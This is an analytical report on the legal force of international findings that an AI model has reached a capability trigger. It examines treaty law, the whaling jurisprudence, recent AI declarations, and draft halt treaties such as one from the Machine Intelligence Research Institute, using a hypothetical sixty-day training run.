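# Binding and advisory force of international findings that an AI capability trigger has been reached

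## From a finding to a stopped training run

States have a legal duty to carry out an international body's *binding decisions* but may lawfully decline to follow its *recommendations*. The difference will matter a great deal if states ever give an international body the job of finding that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold. Some governments are already considering similar ideas. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could, among other things, convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. But a meeting of states does not stop a developer. That requires several separate pieces of law to be in place and to work in the right order.

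### Training runs and triggers

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Using the finished model, for example to answer questions, is called inference. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that the practical limit is about nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms.

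The big run also comes at the end of a long process of smaller experiments, data generation and models that the company never releases, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. This complicates a *halt*, meaning a required stop to a training run or to a class of training runs, because a developer that must stop one run can carry on with the experiments that feed the next. UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did something similar by choice in late 2026. It postponed pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks while smaller internal research continued.

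A *trigger* is a capability or event, defined in advance, that is supposed to lead to a halt. Capability triggers are harder to handle than limits on computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. An inspector can in principle work out before a run starts whether it will pass that number. Capabilities can't be worked out in advance this way, so someone has to test the model, or a partly trained version of it, and judge the results. A *trigger finding* is an authorised body's formal statement, based on that judgement, that a model has reached a trigger. Scher and colleagues prefer a conservatively low limit on computing partly because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous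 capabilities, which is a fair objection to relying on capability triggers alone.

Automated AI research is the capability that matters most here. Scher and colleagues argue that AI systems that can improve AI systems might set off a feedback loop and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They also argue that training must stop before a dangerous model exists, because after that governments must control the model's use as well as any further training.

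The training stops of 2026 were the developers' own decisions. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and has since cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). UA.News reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has concluded that only legislation can secure widespread compliance, though he was writing about United States law. The US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus noted in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

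### Consent, ratification and parties

A treaty binds a state only if that state has agreed to it. Even the UN Security Council's power to impose measures on governments rests on a treaty, the UN Charter. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a *party* as a state that has consented to a treaty that is in force for it. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for other states without their consent.

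A government cannot avoid these rules by staying out of the Vienna Convention. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the Convention, took the view in 1959 that the law of treaties is part of general customary law, the rules that states follow as law even without a treaty.

A state consents to most multilateral treaties in two steps. Its government first signs the treaty and later ratifies it. Signature alone does not make the state a party. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* explains that the gap gives the state time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty will require before its international duties begin. There is generally no deadline for ratification.

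"Ratification" refers to two different acts. One is a vote in a national legislature, which does not by itself commit the state to any other state. The other is the international act of depositing a signed instrument, often with the UN Secretary-General. The treaty then binds the state once it enters into force for that state.

A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must still refrain, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty probably doesn't require the state to stop a private company's training run, because it only restricts the state's own acts and the run is the company's. According to the Handbook, a signature subject to ratification also creates no positive obligations.

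States can agree in advance to be bound by a body's later decisions without a new ratification, an arrangement known as *delegated decision power*. An AI treaty could use this arrangement to let a body order a halt to training. Alternatively, the treaty itself could require a halt once a model reaches the trigger, and the body would decide only whether the model has reached it. Under either design, states consent before the body makes its finding, but it can be hard to tell from a treaty's wording whether they have done so.

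The Vienna Convention applies to agreements between states, and a company cannot become a party to one. A treaty binds the company's home state across its whole territory (Article 29), so if the state has promised that nobody will do a certain kind of training, it must make sure that firms there stop. This usually requires an *implementing law*, which is national legislation or regulation that makes the international obligation binding on people and companies. The exception is a *directly enforceable* treaty, which national courts apply as it stands. A state that fails to legislate cannot use its own law as an excuse (Article 27). A state can therefore be in breach of a treaty while a developer on its territory lawfully continues training.

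Which countries consent matters as much as how they consent. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

### The four links

In a hypothetical case, a body set up under an AI treaty finds on day 0 that a model in training at a private US developer has crossed the agreed threshold for automating AI research. No such treaty or finding exists. The training run has 60 days left.

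For the finding to stop the run, four things have to happen in order:

1. The body makes the finding, acting within its authority.
2. The finding creates an obligation for states, including the United States.
3. National law passes that obligation on to the developer.
4. The developer stops, and the stop survives a challenge in court.

The first link can fail in two ways. There may be no finding, because the developer refuses to let the body test the model or because the body's members disagree about what the tests show. Or the body may announce a finding that it had no authority to make. Governments might still take such an announcement seriously, as they might a good expert report, but it would not bind them.

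The second link depends on the treaty's wording and membership. If the treaty allows the body only to recommend, its finding is only a recommendation. If the United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, the finding may bind every party but not the United States, the one state whose law governs the developer. A reservation, which is a statement by which a joining state excludes or modifies a provision for itself, could have the same effect. The Vienna Convention permits reservations unless the treaty prohibits them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. A reservation against the halt clause of a halt treaty would probably be incompatible, but careful drafters would prohibit it expressly to avoid dispute.

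At the third link, a treaty can be legally binding and still fail to stop a training run. Suppose the United States has joined the treaty without reservations and now owes the other parties a halt. If Congress has passed no implementing law and no existing statute applies, no official has the power to order the developer to stop. The developer's lawyers can then advise, as early as day 0, that training may continue.

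Suppose instead that the law exists and an agency issues the order on day 10. The developer sues, and a judge suspends the order while the case proceeds. If the suspension lasts until day 60, the developer finishes training the model. If the government then wins on day 200, the ruling will establish that the order was lawful, but training will have ended 140 days earlier.

In all of these cases the finding is advisory in practice, because the developer alone decides whether the run continues, but it may still be binding in law. If the chain broke at the third or fourth link, the United States would still be in breach of its duty to the other parties, and under Article 27 it could not excuse the breach on the ground that its own legislature or courts had prevented it from complying.

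Sixty days is short by the standards of treaty law. A state can take years to ratify a treaty, and the Vienna Convention gives other states twelve months to object to a reservation before their silence counts as acceptance. The consent and the implementing law therefore have to exist before day 0, so that only the finding, the order and the lawsuit have to fit within the sixty days. It matters little whether the run began before the treaty entered into force, because Article 28 of the Convention excludes situations that had ended by then, and not a run still in progress.

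How much of a training run a halt would prevent depends on the run's length. Day 0 would fall a little over a third of the way through a run as long as GPT-4's reported 90 to 100 days, but more than three-quarters of the way through a nine-month run. By that point in the longer run, most of the money would have been spent, and the developer would presumably be more inclined to fight the halt.

### Force, enforcement and compliance

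*Legal force* is whether a duty exists, *enforcement* is what follows a breach, and *compliance* is whether conduct matches the rule. People often call a rule "not really binding" when they mean that nobody will punish a breach, or that states tend to ignore it, but those are problems of enforcement and compliance. In the 60-day case, a lawyer could determine legal force on day 0 from the treaty text and the list of parties, before anyone had obeyed or disobeyed.

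Whether a state has a duty to comply is separate from whether it faces penalties or pressure. Scher and colleagues propose enforcement measures that start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate to other means of disrupting a project. They aim their export controls on chips mainly at states outside the agreement. Those states would face pressure even though, under Article 34, they would have no obligations under the agreement.

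Compliance is easier to misread than implementation or effectiveness. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes the three. Implementation is putting a commitment into practice through laws, regulations and enforcement, and effectiveness is the degree to which a rule brings about the desired change in behaviour. States can comply without implementing anything. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, and compliance was nearly perfect. After the Soviet economy collapsed, the Soviet Union's successor states met the terms of many environmental treaties because their factories had closed.

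The United States could likewise comply with a halt to the 60-day run without the treaty or the finding having any effect. The developer might run out of money on day 20 and switch off its chips, or it might stop out of its own caution, as OpenAI did in September 2026. A treaty whose trigger is far beyond anything developers are close to building would show perfect compliance for years. Raustiala warns that high compliance may even be a sign of low effectiveness, which is a reason to be careful with simple counts of how often states obey.

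Reported counts can also be wrong. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union may have substantially exceeded its whaling quotas while falsifying its catch data to appear compliant. A developer that keeps its own training logs could falsify them too, unless someone else can check the chips.

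## What makes an international finding binding

In the sixty-day case, whether the finding obliges the United States to halt the run depends on the legal text behind it, not on how accurately the experts assessed the model.

### Reading the text

An international body's findings can legally bind states only if the document that sets up the body is a treaty or rests on one. If governments create an AI body by political declaration, its "decisions" cannot legally bind them. Treaties can be hard to tell from declarations, and the International Law Commission is still working on the distinction. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented five draft conclusions that focus on whether the participants intended to be legally bound. A clause stating that the agreement is not binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter, though other provisions may contradict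 it. The title is weaker evidence, since a "memorandum of understanding" can be a treaty.

It is harder to tell whether an agreement is binding when the text doesn't say. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) takes the practical view that significant agreements between states are binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. According to Fife, some members of the Commission's drafting committee would infer nothing from silence. An AI agreement should state whether it is binding.

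Within a treaty, lawyers look for a clause empowering the body to decide, the verb used in the body's act, and a promise by the parties to carry out the act. The UN Charter has all of these for the Security Council, including members' promise in Article 25 to carry out its decisions, but the International Court of Justice (1971) gave a separate test for reading individual Council resolutions.

The 1946 whaling convention gives the International Whaling Commission (IWC) both binding and advisory powers. The IWC can amend the convention's Schedule, which contains the catch limits, by a three-fourths majority of votes cast, and an amendment binds each party that does not object. Under Article VI, it can also make recommendations on any matter relating to whales. The International Court of Justice (2014), in its judgment on Japan's Antarctic whaling, treated the amendments as binding and the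 recommendations as non-binding. Whether an IWC decision can bind parties therefore depends on the article under which the IWC adopted it.

The verb is useful evidence of whether a finding binds. "Decides" and "shall" point towards a duty, while "recommends" and "should" point away from one. But bodies use these words loosely. In a separate opinion on a General Assembly voting rule for "decisions" about South West Africa, now Namibia, Judge Hersch Lauterpacht read the word as covering resolutions of every kind, most of which only recommend (International Court of Justice, 1955). Some Assembly resolutions, such as those that admit new members or divide up the UN's expenses, do have full legal effect, because the Assembly has the power to make binding decisions on those matters.

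A commitment worded with "shall" can also require very little. The International Monetary Fund's articles require members to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, which Abbott and colleagues class as a weak obligation at best. A promise to "take appropriate measures" after a trigger finding would have a similar problem, because a government could argue that extra monitoring was appropriate and a halt was not.

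If a treaty's wording leaves doubt, Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention govern how it is interpreted. Under Article 31, interpreters must read the treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose (Villiger 2009, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). The context includes the preamble and annexes. Interpreters must also take account of later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, and of later practice that shows such agreement. Under Article 32, they may use the negotiating record to confirm the result. They may use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result (Villiger 2009).

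Suppose the AI treaty reads: "When the Board determines that a model has reached a trigger, Parties shall take appropriate measures." The ordinary meaning leaves the choice of measures to each party. An annex headed "Appropriate measures" that listed only a halt would change that reading, because the annex is part of the context. A preamble about preventing dangerous training would slightly support a duty to halt, but a general purpose can't supply a specific duty that the negotiators left out. If the record showed that they had deleted the words "including a halt" from an earlier draft, the government that wanted to continue would have the better case.

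### Three ways to write the duty

A treaty drafter can avoid most of this by choosing openly between three designs. One sample clause for each shows the difference:

- **Binding order:** "The Board may decide that a training run shall halt, and each Party shall carry out that decision."
- **Built-in duty:** "Each Party shall halt a training run in its territory within seven days after the Board finds that the model has reached a trigger."
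- **Adopted advice:** "Each Party to this Protocol shall halt a training run when the Advisory Panel established by the Framework Agreement advises that the model has reached a trigger."

A binding order itself creates the duty to comply, and the treaty need not make that duty depend on the order being scientifically right. The United States would still have to halt even if it thought the Board had misread the tests. It would have a stronger argument if the Board had exceeded its powers or broken procedure, for example by acting on a hacking capability when the agreed trigger covers only automated AI research, or by ordering the halt without the required majority.

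When the duty is built in, the Board only supplies the fact that activates the parties' promise. Any dispute is then about whether that fact exists, so the wording of the condition matters. The sample clause attaches the duty to the Board's finding, so a reluctant government would have to argue that the Board never made a valid one. If the clause said "when a model reaches a trigger", the finding would only be evidence, and the government could present its own test results and deny that the duty had begun.

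But it could not settle the point by assertion. The whaling convention exempts whaling under permits that a government grants "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan at first argued that the International Court of Justice could check its judgement only for arbitrariness, manifest unreasonableness or bad faith. Late in the hearings, Japan accepted a test of objective reasonableness. The Court held that whether whaling is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", and it looked to Japan to explain the objective basis for its permits. A court could ask the United States for the same kind of explanation about a model. But the whaling judgment came almost four years after Australia filed the case, and the training run has sixty days left, so attaching the duty to the finding is safer.

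When a second instrument, such as a protocol, adopts a panel's advice, the duty to follow the advice comes from that instrument and not from the panel's own statement. A government that dislikes the advice therefore has little reason to challenge the panel's powers. It would question whether it ever joined the protocol, and whether the protocol covers future advice or only advice that existed when states signed. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations is a precedent. When the UN and a member state disagree about that convention, they ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which the convention requires both to accept as decisive. The adopting instrument could also be a national licensing law, which would give a company a duty at home although its government had none towards other states.

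### Between duty and advice

A recommendation can create some duties even though the state may lawfully refuse to follow it. Lauterpacht gave the classic account of this in the same 1955 opinion. South Africa was governing South West Africa under a mandate from the League of Nations, whose Council had supervised it by unanimous vote. The UN General Assembly had since taken over supervision and wanted to vote by a two-thirds majority. Lauterpacht agreed that it could, partly because its recommendations had less legal force than the Council's resolutions, so the change didn't make the supervision stricter overall. AI negotiators will probably face the same trade-off between voting rules and legal force, because a government that would accept majority voting on recommendations may demand a veto over binding decisions.

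Lauterpacht drew his evidence largely from the trust territories, which states administered under UN supervision. Those states often refused the UN's recommendations, and nobody seriously challenged their right to do so. When they turned down proposals to reform tribal institutions in Tanganyika and to introduce universal suffrage in Western Samoa, they gave reasons each time. Lauterpacht concluded that a state must consider such a recommendation in good faith and explain any decision not to follow it. He called this obligation rudimentary and imperfect, but still legal. A state that persistently disregards a series of recommendations might eventually go from acting improperly to acting illegally.

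This would not help much on day 0, because a single finding about a single training run is not a series, and sixty days leave little time for persistence. The opinion also has limited authority, since Lauterpacht was one judge giving his own reasons, and he relied partly on agreements in which the administering states had promised to collaborate with the UN's organs. He also made a practical argument against binding recommendations, which was that a body that meets occasionally, under pressure of business and sometimes without expert advice, may recommend something untimely or impractical. A permanent AI body with its own testers would answer part of that concern, but it wouldn't be responsible for governing the country.

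In 2014 the full International Court of Justice adopted a similar but narrower position. Australia argued that IWC resolutions showed how the parties themselves understood the research exemption, and that Japan could therefore kill whales for research only when non-lethal methods were unavailable. The Court rejected this for two reasons. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not show agreement between the parties under Article 31. The resolutions and guidelines that had consensus support asked governments only to take non-lethal methods into account.

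The Court nevertheless held that parties have a duty to co-operate with the IWC and its Scientific Committee, and so should give "due regard" to recommendations calling for an assessment of non-lethal alternatives. Japan accepted that it had this obligation. When a judge asked what analysis it had done before setting its catch targets, Japan pointed to a one-page summary of opposing views from a 1997 review of its previous programme, and to an unpublished 2007 paper. The paper also dealt with the previous programme, and was written two years after Japan had proposed the new one. Japan had roughly doubled its annual target for minke whales, from 400 to 850. The Court found this hard to reconcile with due regard.

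Japan lost because its permits fell outside the research exemption, which left its whaling in breach of the Schedule's binding limits. The Court treated Japan's neglect of the recommendations as part of the evidence that the programme was unreasonable, but did not treat refusal to follow them as a breach in itself. The preamble to the IWC's *Resolution 2014-5* (2014) repeats the duty of due regard, but the resolution is only a recommendation.

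A treaty can make this kind of duty explicit through a *comply-or-explain* clause, which requires a state either to follow a recommendation or to give reasons for declining. In EU banking, national supervisors have two months to say whether they will follow a new guideline from the European Banking Authority, and must give reasons if they will not. An AI version might read: "Within ten days of a finding, each Party concerned shall halt the run or publish its reasons for allowing it to continue." The deadline matters because an explanation two months after the finding would be worthless. The clause should also require the testing evidence behind the explanation. Otherwise a government could publish a brief statement about national competitiveness and claim to have complied, and a court could object only by relying on a general duty of good faith or co-operation.

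The General Assembly, the Security Council and certain other UN bodies can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which does not in itself bind the body that asked or any state. But the Court may conclude that a state already has a duty under a treaty or customary law, and that duty is binding even if the opinion is not. A resolution reprinted by AALCO, the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, treated the Court's opinions of 1950, 1955 and 1956, together with a 1962 judgment, as establishing that South Africa still had obligations under its mandate. Similarly, an opinion could clarify whether an AI treaty requires a halt, but if the treaty contained only a power to recommend, the Court could not turn that power into a duty to stop.

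### Whether legal force comes in degrees

Abbott and colleagues rate these arrangements on three scales instead of sorting them all into "hard" and "soft" law. *Obligation* is whether a rule legally binds states, *precision* is how clearly it defines the required conduct, and *delegation* is how much authority states have given third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes or make further rules. The scales can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The 1985 Vienna ozone convention is also binding, but most of its substantive commitments are worded generally. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and co-operation in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly non-binding.

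A halt based on a limit on computing power could follow the test-ban model, with almost no delegation, while one based on a capability trigger needs a body to judge the tests. A binding promise to halt "with due regard to national circumstances" might restrain a government less than its lawyers first assume.

The objection is that a duty either exists or it doesn't. If the other parties sue over the sixty-day run, the court has to decide whether the United States broke an obligation, and it cannot rule that the obligation was 60 per cent binding. *The Concept of Legalization* concedes much of this in a footnote that describes states as accepting a particular rule "as binding or not binding" in international law. The article's scale of obligation mostly measures other things, such as how many conditions and exceptions a promise contains and how firmly the parties worded it.

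The objection seems right about whether a duty exists, but the three scales still help describe what the duty requires and who gets to apply it. On this view, Lauterpacht's "imperfect" obligation is a complete duty to consider a recommendation and explain a refusal, rather than a partial duty to comply. A government could let the run finish without breaching this duty if it weighed the finding in good faith and published its reasons, but not if it ignored the finding and stayed silent.

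## The legal force of findings in AI declarations and draft treaties

As of late November 2026, no major international text on AI requires a state to halt a training run because an outside body has found that a model has reached a trigger. Most of the texts governments have signed are political declarations, and the one treaty among them leaves the judgement to each party. Binding halts appear only in drafts written by researchers.

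### What governments have signed

The *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* of 21 September 2026 comes closest to describing a trigger finding, but it asks UN member states only to "explore creating" an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A government could satisfy that request by holding one seminar on the idea. Nothing in the Call requires states to attend a meeting convened by the institution or to do anything afterwards.

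The President of the Republic of Finland published the Call with 22 signatories from the European Commission and 20 states: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By November the number of states had risen to 32, according to a count by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The Call is not a treaty, although those who signed for states at the launch had the rank to conclude one. All were heads of state, heads of government or foreign ministers, who can commit their states without special authority under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention.

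The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as signatories of the declaration of 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron of France claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that the text stayed open to new signatories, which probably explains most of the differences between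 these counts.

The governments made mild promises in Paris. They "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "commit" to offering whistleblowers secure channels, and see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

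The developers make the strongest promise about stopping, committing to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including during training. However, no signatory promises to use these mechanisms after a particular finding. If an evaluator published results showing that a model could automate AI research, the developer could continue training without breaking this promise. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so continuing would break that commitment if such a standard required a halt.

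The Declaration has no clause on whether it is legally binding, and Fife's draft conclusions do not easily resolve such cases. Its title is weak evidence too, because the French presidency published the same text as a "call", in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The better evidence that it is not binding is that companies signed it alongside governments, which would be very unusual for a treaty, and that it uses verbs such as "recognize" and "commit" but never "shall".

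Two weeks after Paris, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados closed an AI safety summit in Bridgetown with another call. Guterres asked states "to begin discussions" on an AI risk management framework and to develop it "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Both are requests from the summit's hosts. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* described the closing text as a political appeal and found no evidence of support from Washington or Beijing.

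Gill has said that the framework would be a structure within which countries could build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation. A finding by its overseers would therefore presumably be a recommendation, even if every state joined on schedule. Mottley also wants buyers of AI systems to have an off switch as a condition of purchase. The switch would let Barbados stop using a model but not halt a training run in California.

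The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, could make findings about AI capabilities. Its mandate is to assess the evidence and publish an annual summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel could report, for example, that models can automate AI research, but recommending a halt would probably exceed its mandate, so its findings would have even less force than a recommendation.

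The treaty in this group is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This resembles the duty Lauterpacht described to consider a recommendation in good faith, except that no outside body makes a recommendation. Each party decides for itself whether there is a problem and what to do about it. The convention also largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, so most training runs would fall outside it.

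### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for a halt, have agreed to talk. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both announced a dialogue "to exchange views" on AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Neither statement, as quoted there, specifies when a government must use the channel. The channel is also for incidents, in which something has already gone wrong, but a model can reach a capability trigger without an incident. Trump said after the meeting that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree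 to set up AI safety channel*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control and ensure that each side alerts the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The main result so far is their agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Bessent announced this on television and that neither government included it in a written statement.

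An unwritten agreement can still be binding, because Article 3 of the Vienna Convention preserves whatever legal force such agreements have. But it would be hard to prove what the two men agreed or that they meant to create a legal duty. In any case, the agreement concerns military decisions, not training.

### Whether to start with non-binding texts

Supporters of non-binding texts can point to speed. The Call gained twelve states in about two months, less time than many legislatures would need to schedule a debate on ratification. Companies can sign such texts too, so the developers who would have to stop a training run can make promises themselves. Gill told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that international work can make national approaches stronger and more compatible "without imposing a single model", and that countries differ greatly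 in their capacity to assess AI risks. A treaty body would also need agreed tests before rival governments would accept its findings, and the Paris signatories have at least promised to work on common methods.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, has criticised the Paris text as too weak. As Stanciuc noted, it contains no shared risk limits, so even perfectly comparable test results would not establish when to stop. Olson made a similar complaint in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* about the vague statement that around 60 countries signed at an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025. She wanted a deadline for binding international law and clearer capability thresholds that would lead to further audits, and the declaration of November 2026 includes neither.

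Weak texts on AI have a poor record of bringing in reluctant states, which is a common argument for them. The United States refused to sign the statement of February 2025, which required almost nothing of it, and stayed out again in November 2026, although Bessent took part in the meeting. The United Kingdom also declined to sign in 2025, because the text offered too little practical clarity.

The United States and China did both accept the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines that the United States proposed to the G20 group of large economies in September 2026. The principles urge governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye belong to the G20 and also signed the Call, which proposes a new institution. The two positions may be compatible,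 since the principles seem aimed at national regulators. But neither text is binding, so a government can cite whichever suits it.

CeSIA's criticism seems right about halts. Common tests and public promises would make a later treaty easier to operate, but they create no duty that another state could invoke on day 0. Macron has suggested adding force by making agreement to the Paris principles a condition of market access. That force would come from national law, which could apply to American companies selling in those markets even if the United States never signed.

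### Draft treaties

Researchers have been freer than diplomats to write duties into their drafts. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty under which states would ban the development of any AI system above a global cap on computing power, with no need for a capability finding. Their draft left the creation of an enforcement agency to further negotiations. Rebecca Scholefield and co-authors gave findings a larger role in their conditional AI safety treaty of 2025. Above a computing threshold, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Most safety institutes are national bodies with no power over foreign companies, so a pause would still depend on each state's law.

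The most detailed draft is the agreement published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence until it can be made safe. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires written approval from US and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A Coalition Technical Body could monitor the approved runs and, if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", order a pause to one run or a whole class of runs until the body considered them safe.

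The pause order looks like a binding decision, but the drafting is careless on this point. Article III gives the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, a veto over the Technical Body's "recommendations". A few lines later, it gives each Council member a veto over the body's "decisions". A government that wanted to ignore an order could cite the word "recommendations". It could also argue that no clause expressly requires parties to carry out the body's orders. Article I requires them to carry out the obligations and measures "set forth in this Agreement", and an order would be issued later, under the agreement.

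A party that reads the draft in good faith would probably conclude that a pause binds it unless a Council member cancels the order. This is the stronger reading because "order" suggests an obligation, and Scher and colleagues' own commentary describes a body whose rapid decisions can then be vetoed.

The veto exception matters more than the wording because it makes a binding order work much like advice for the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, except that refusing it would take a formal act. Under the initial arrangement, the United States could veto a pause even if it concerned a developer in San Francisco, because the draft does not make members stand aside in their own cases. France would have no veto. Scher and colleagues defend the structure as a reflection of geopolitical reality, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China joining without some such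 protection. A US veto would still have a drawback for Washington, since the Technical Body must give both governments all its information and China would therefore know what the tests had found.

### The thirty-day emergency power

The draft has a second way to stop a run quickly. If inaction poses a security risk, the Technical Body's Director-General can immediately change the computing thresholds, the size at which a chip cluster must be monitored, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and any member can block approval.

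Suppose the run in the sixty-day case is permitted and has used 3 × 10²³ of its planned 5 × 10²³ operations. On day 0 the Technical Body finds that the model can automate AI research, and the Director-General lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³. The run is now illegal and the United States must stop it. On day 30 the United States blocks approval and the old limit returns. If the developer can resume, it finishes on day 90 instead of day 60, and the emergency power has given the two governments time to negotiate.

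The draft leaves unclear whether a member could cancel the change early and whether a halt could outlast it. Article III gives each member a general veto over the Technical Body's decisions, so the United States might claim that it could cancel the change on day 2, although this would largely defeat the purpose of an emergency power. Under Article IV, when a party finds a run above the limit and halts it, the run may resume only with the Technical Body's approval. The body could therefore refuse approval after day 30, and it is unclear whether vetoing that refusal would amount to approval. The draft also does not specify whether the Director-General could impose the same change again for another 30 days.

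### Breach, amendment and withdrawal

If China believed that the United States was ignoring a pause, Article XI of the draft treaty would give the United States 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then determine that a violation had occurred. It could make binding demands, because it can "require" more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, but its role in sanctions and stronger action is advisory, because it can only "call for" the former and "recommend" the latter. Proactive Council decisions need consensus, which would apparently let an accused member block the finding against itself, and the draft provides no route to a court.

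Article XII would let a party with credible evidence that someone is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the Council. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The Council would review them afterwards, so a state could face very heavy enforcement before any neutral body had established that it broke a duty. The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that a training run is one.

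Under Article XIII, the Technical Body may test models and use the results to judge whether the thresholds need revision, so a finding can lead to a new rule for all parties as well as an order about one run. Under Article XIV, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus, with no new ratification and no opt-out period, so two governments could change the duties of every other party. A party that objected could leave under Article XV, but only if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It would have to give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, so it could not lawfully finish a run with sixty days left by withdrawing.

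The draft is weaker on national law. Article IX requires parties to pass whatever laws they need to penalise restricted research, and Article IV requires them not to permit runs above the limits. No clause requires a law empowering them to pass on a pause order. The United States might therefore have domestic power to stop a run above the limits, but not a smaller one that the Technical Body had found dangerous.

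The table compares the official texts with the three ways in which the Institute's draft could stop a run.

| Text | Act produced | Duty created for states | Opt-out or veto | National law required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | A meeting of states, if they create the institution | None | None needed | No |
| Paris Declaration | Published evaluation findings | No legal duty; developers promise shutdown mechanisms | None needed | No |
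| Bridgetown call | None yet | None | None needed | Left to each state |
| UN scientific panel | Scientific assessment | None | None needed | No |
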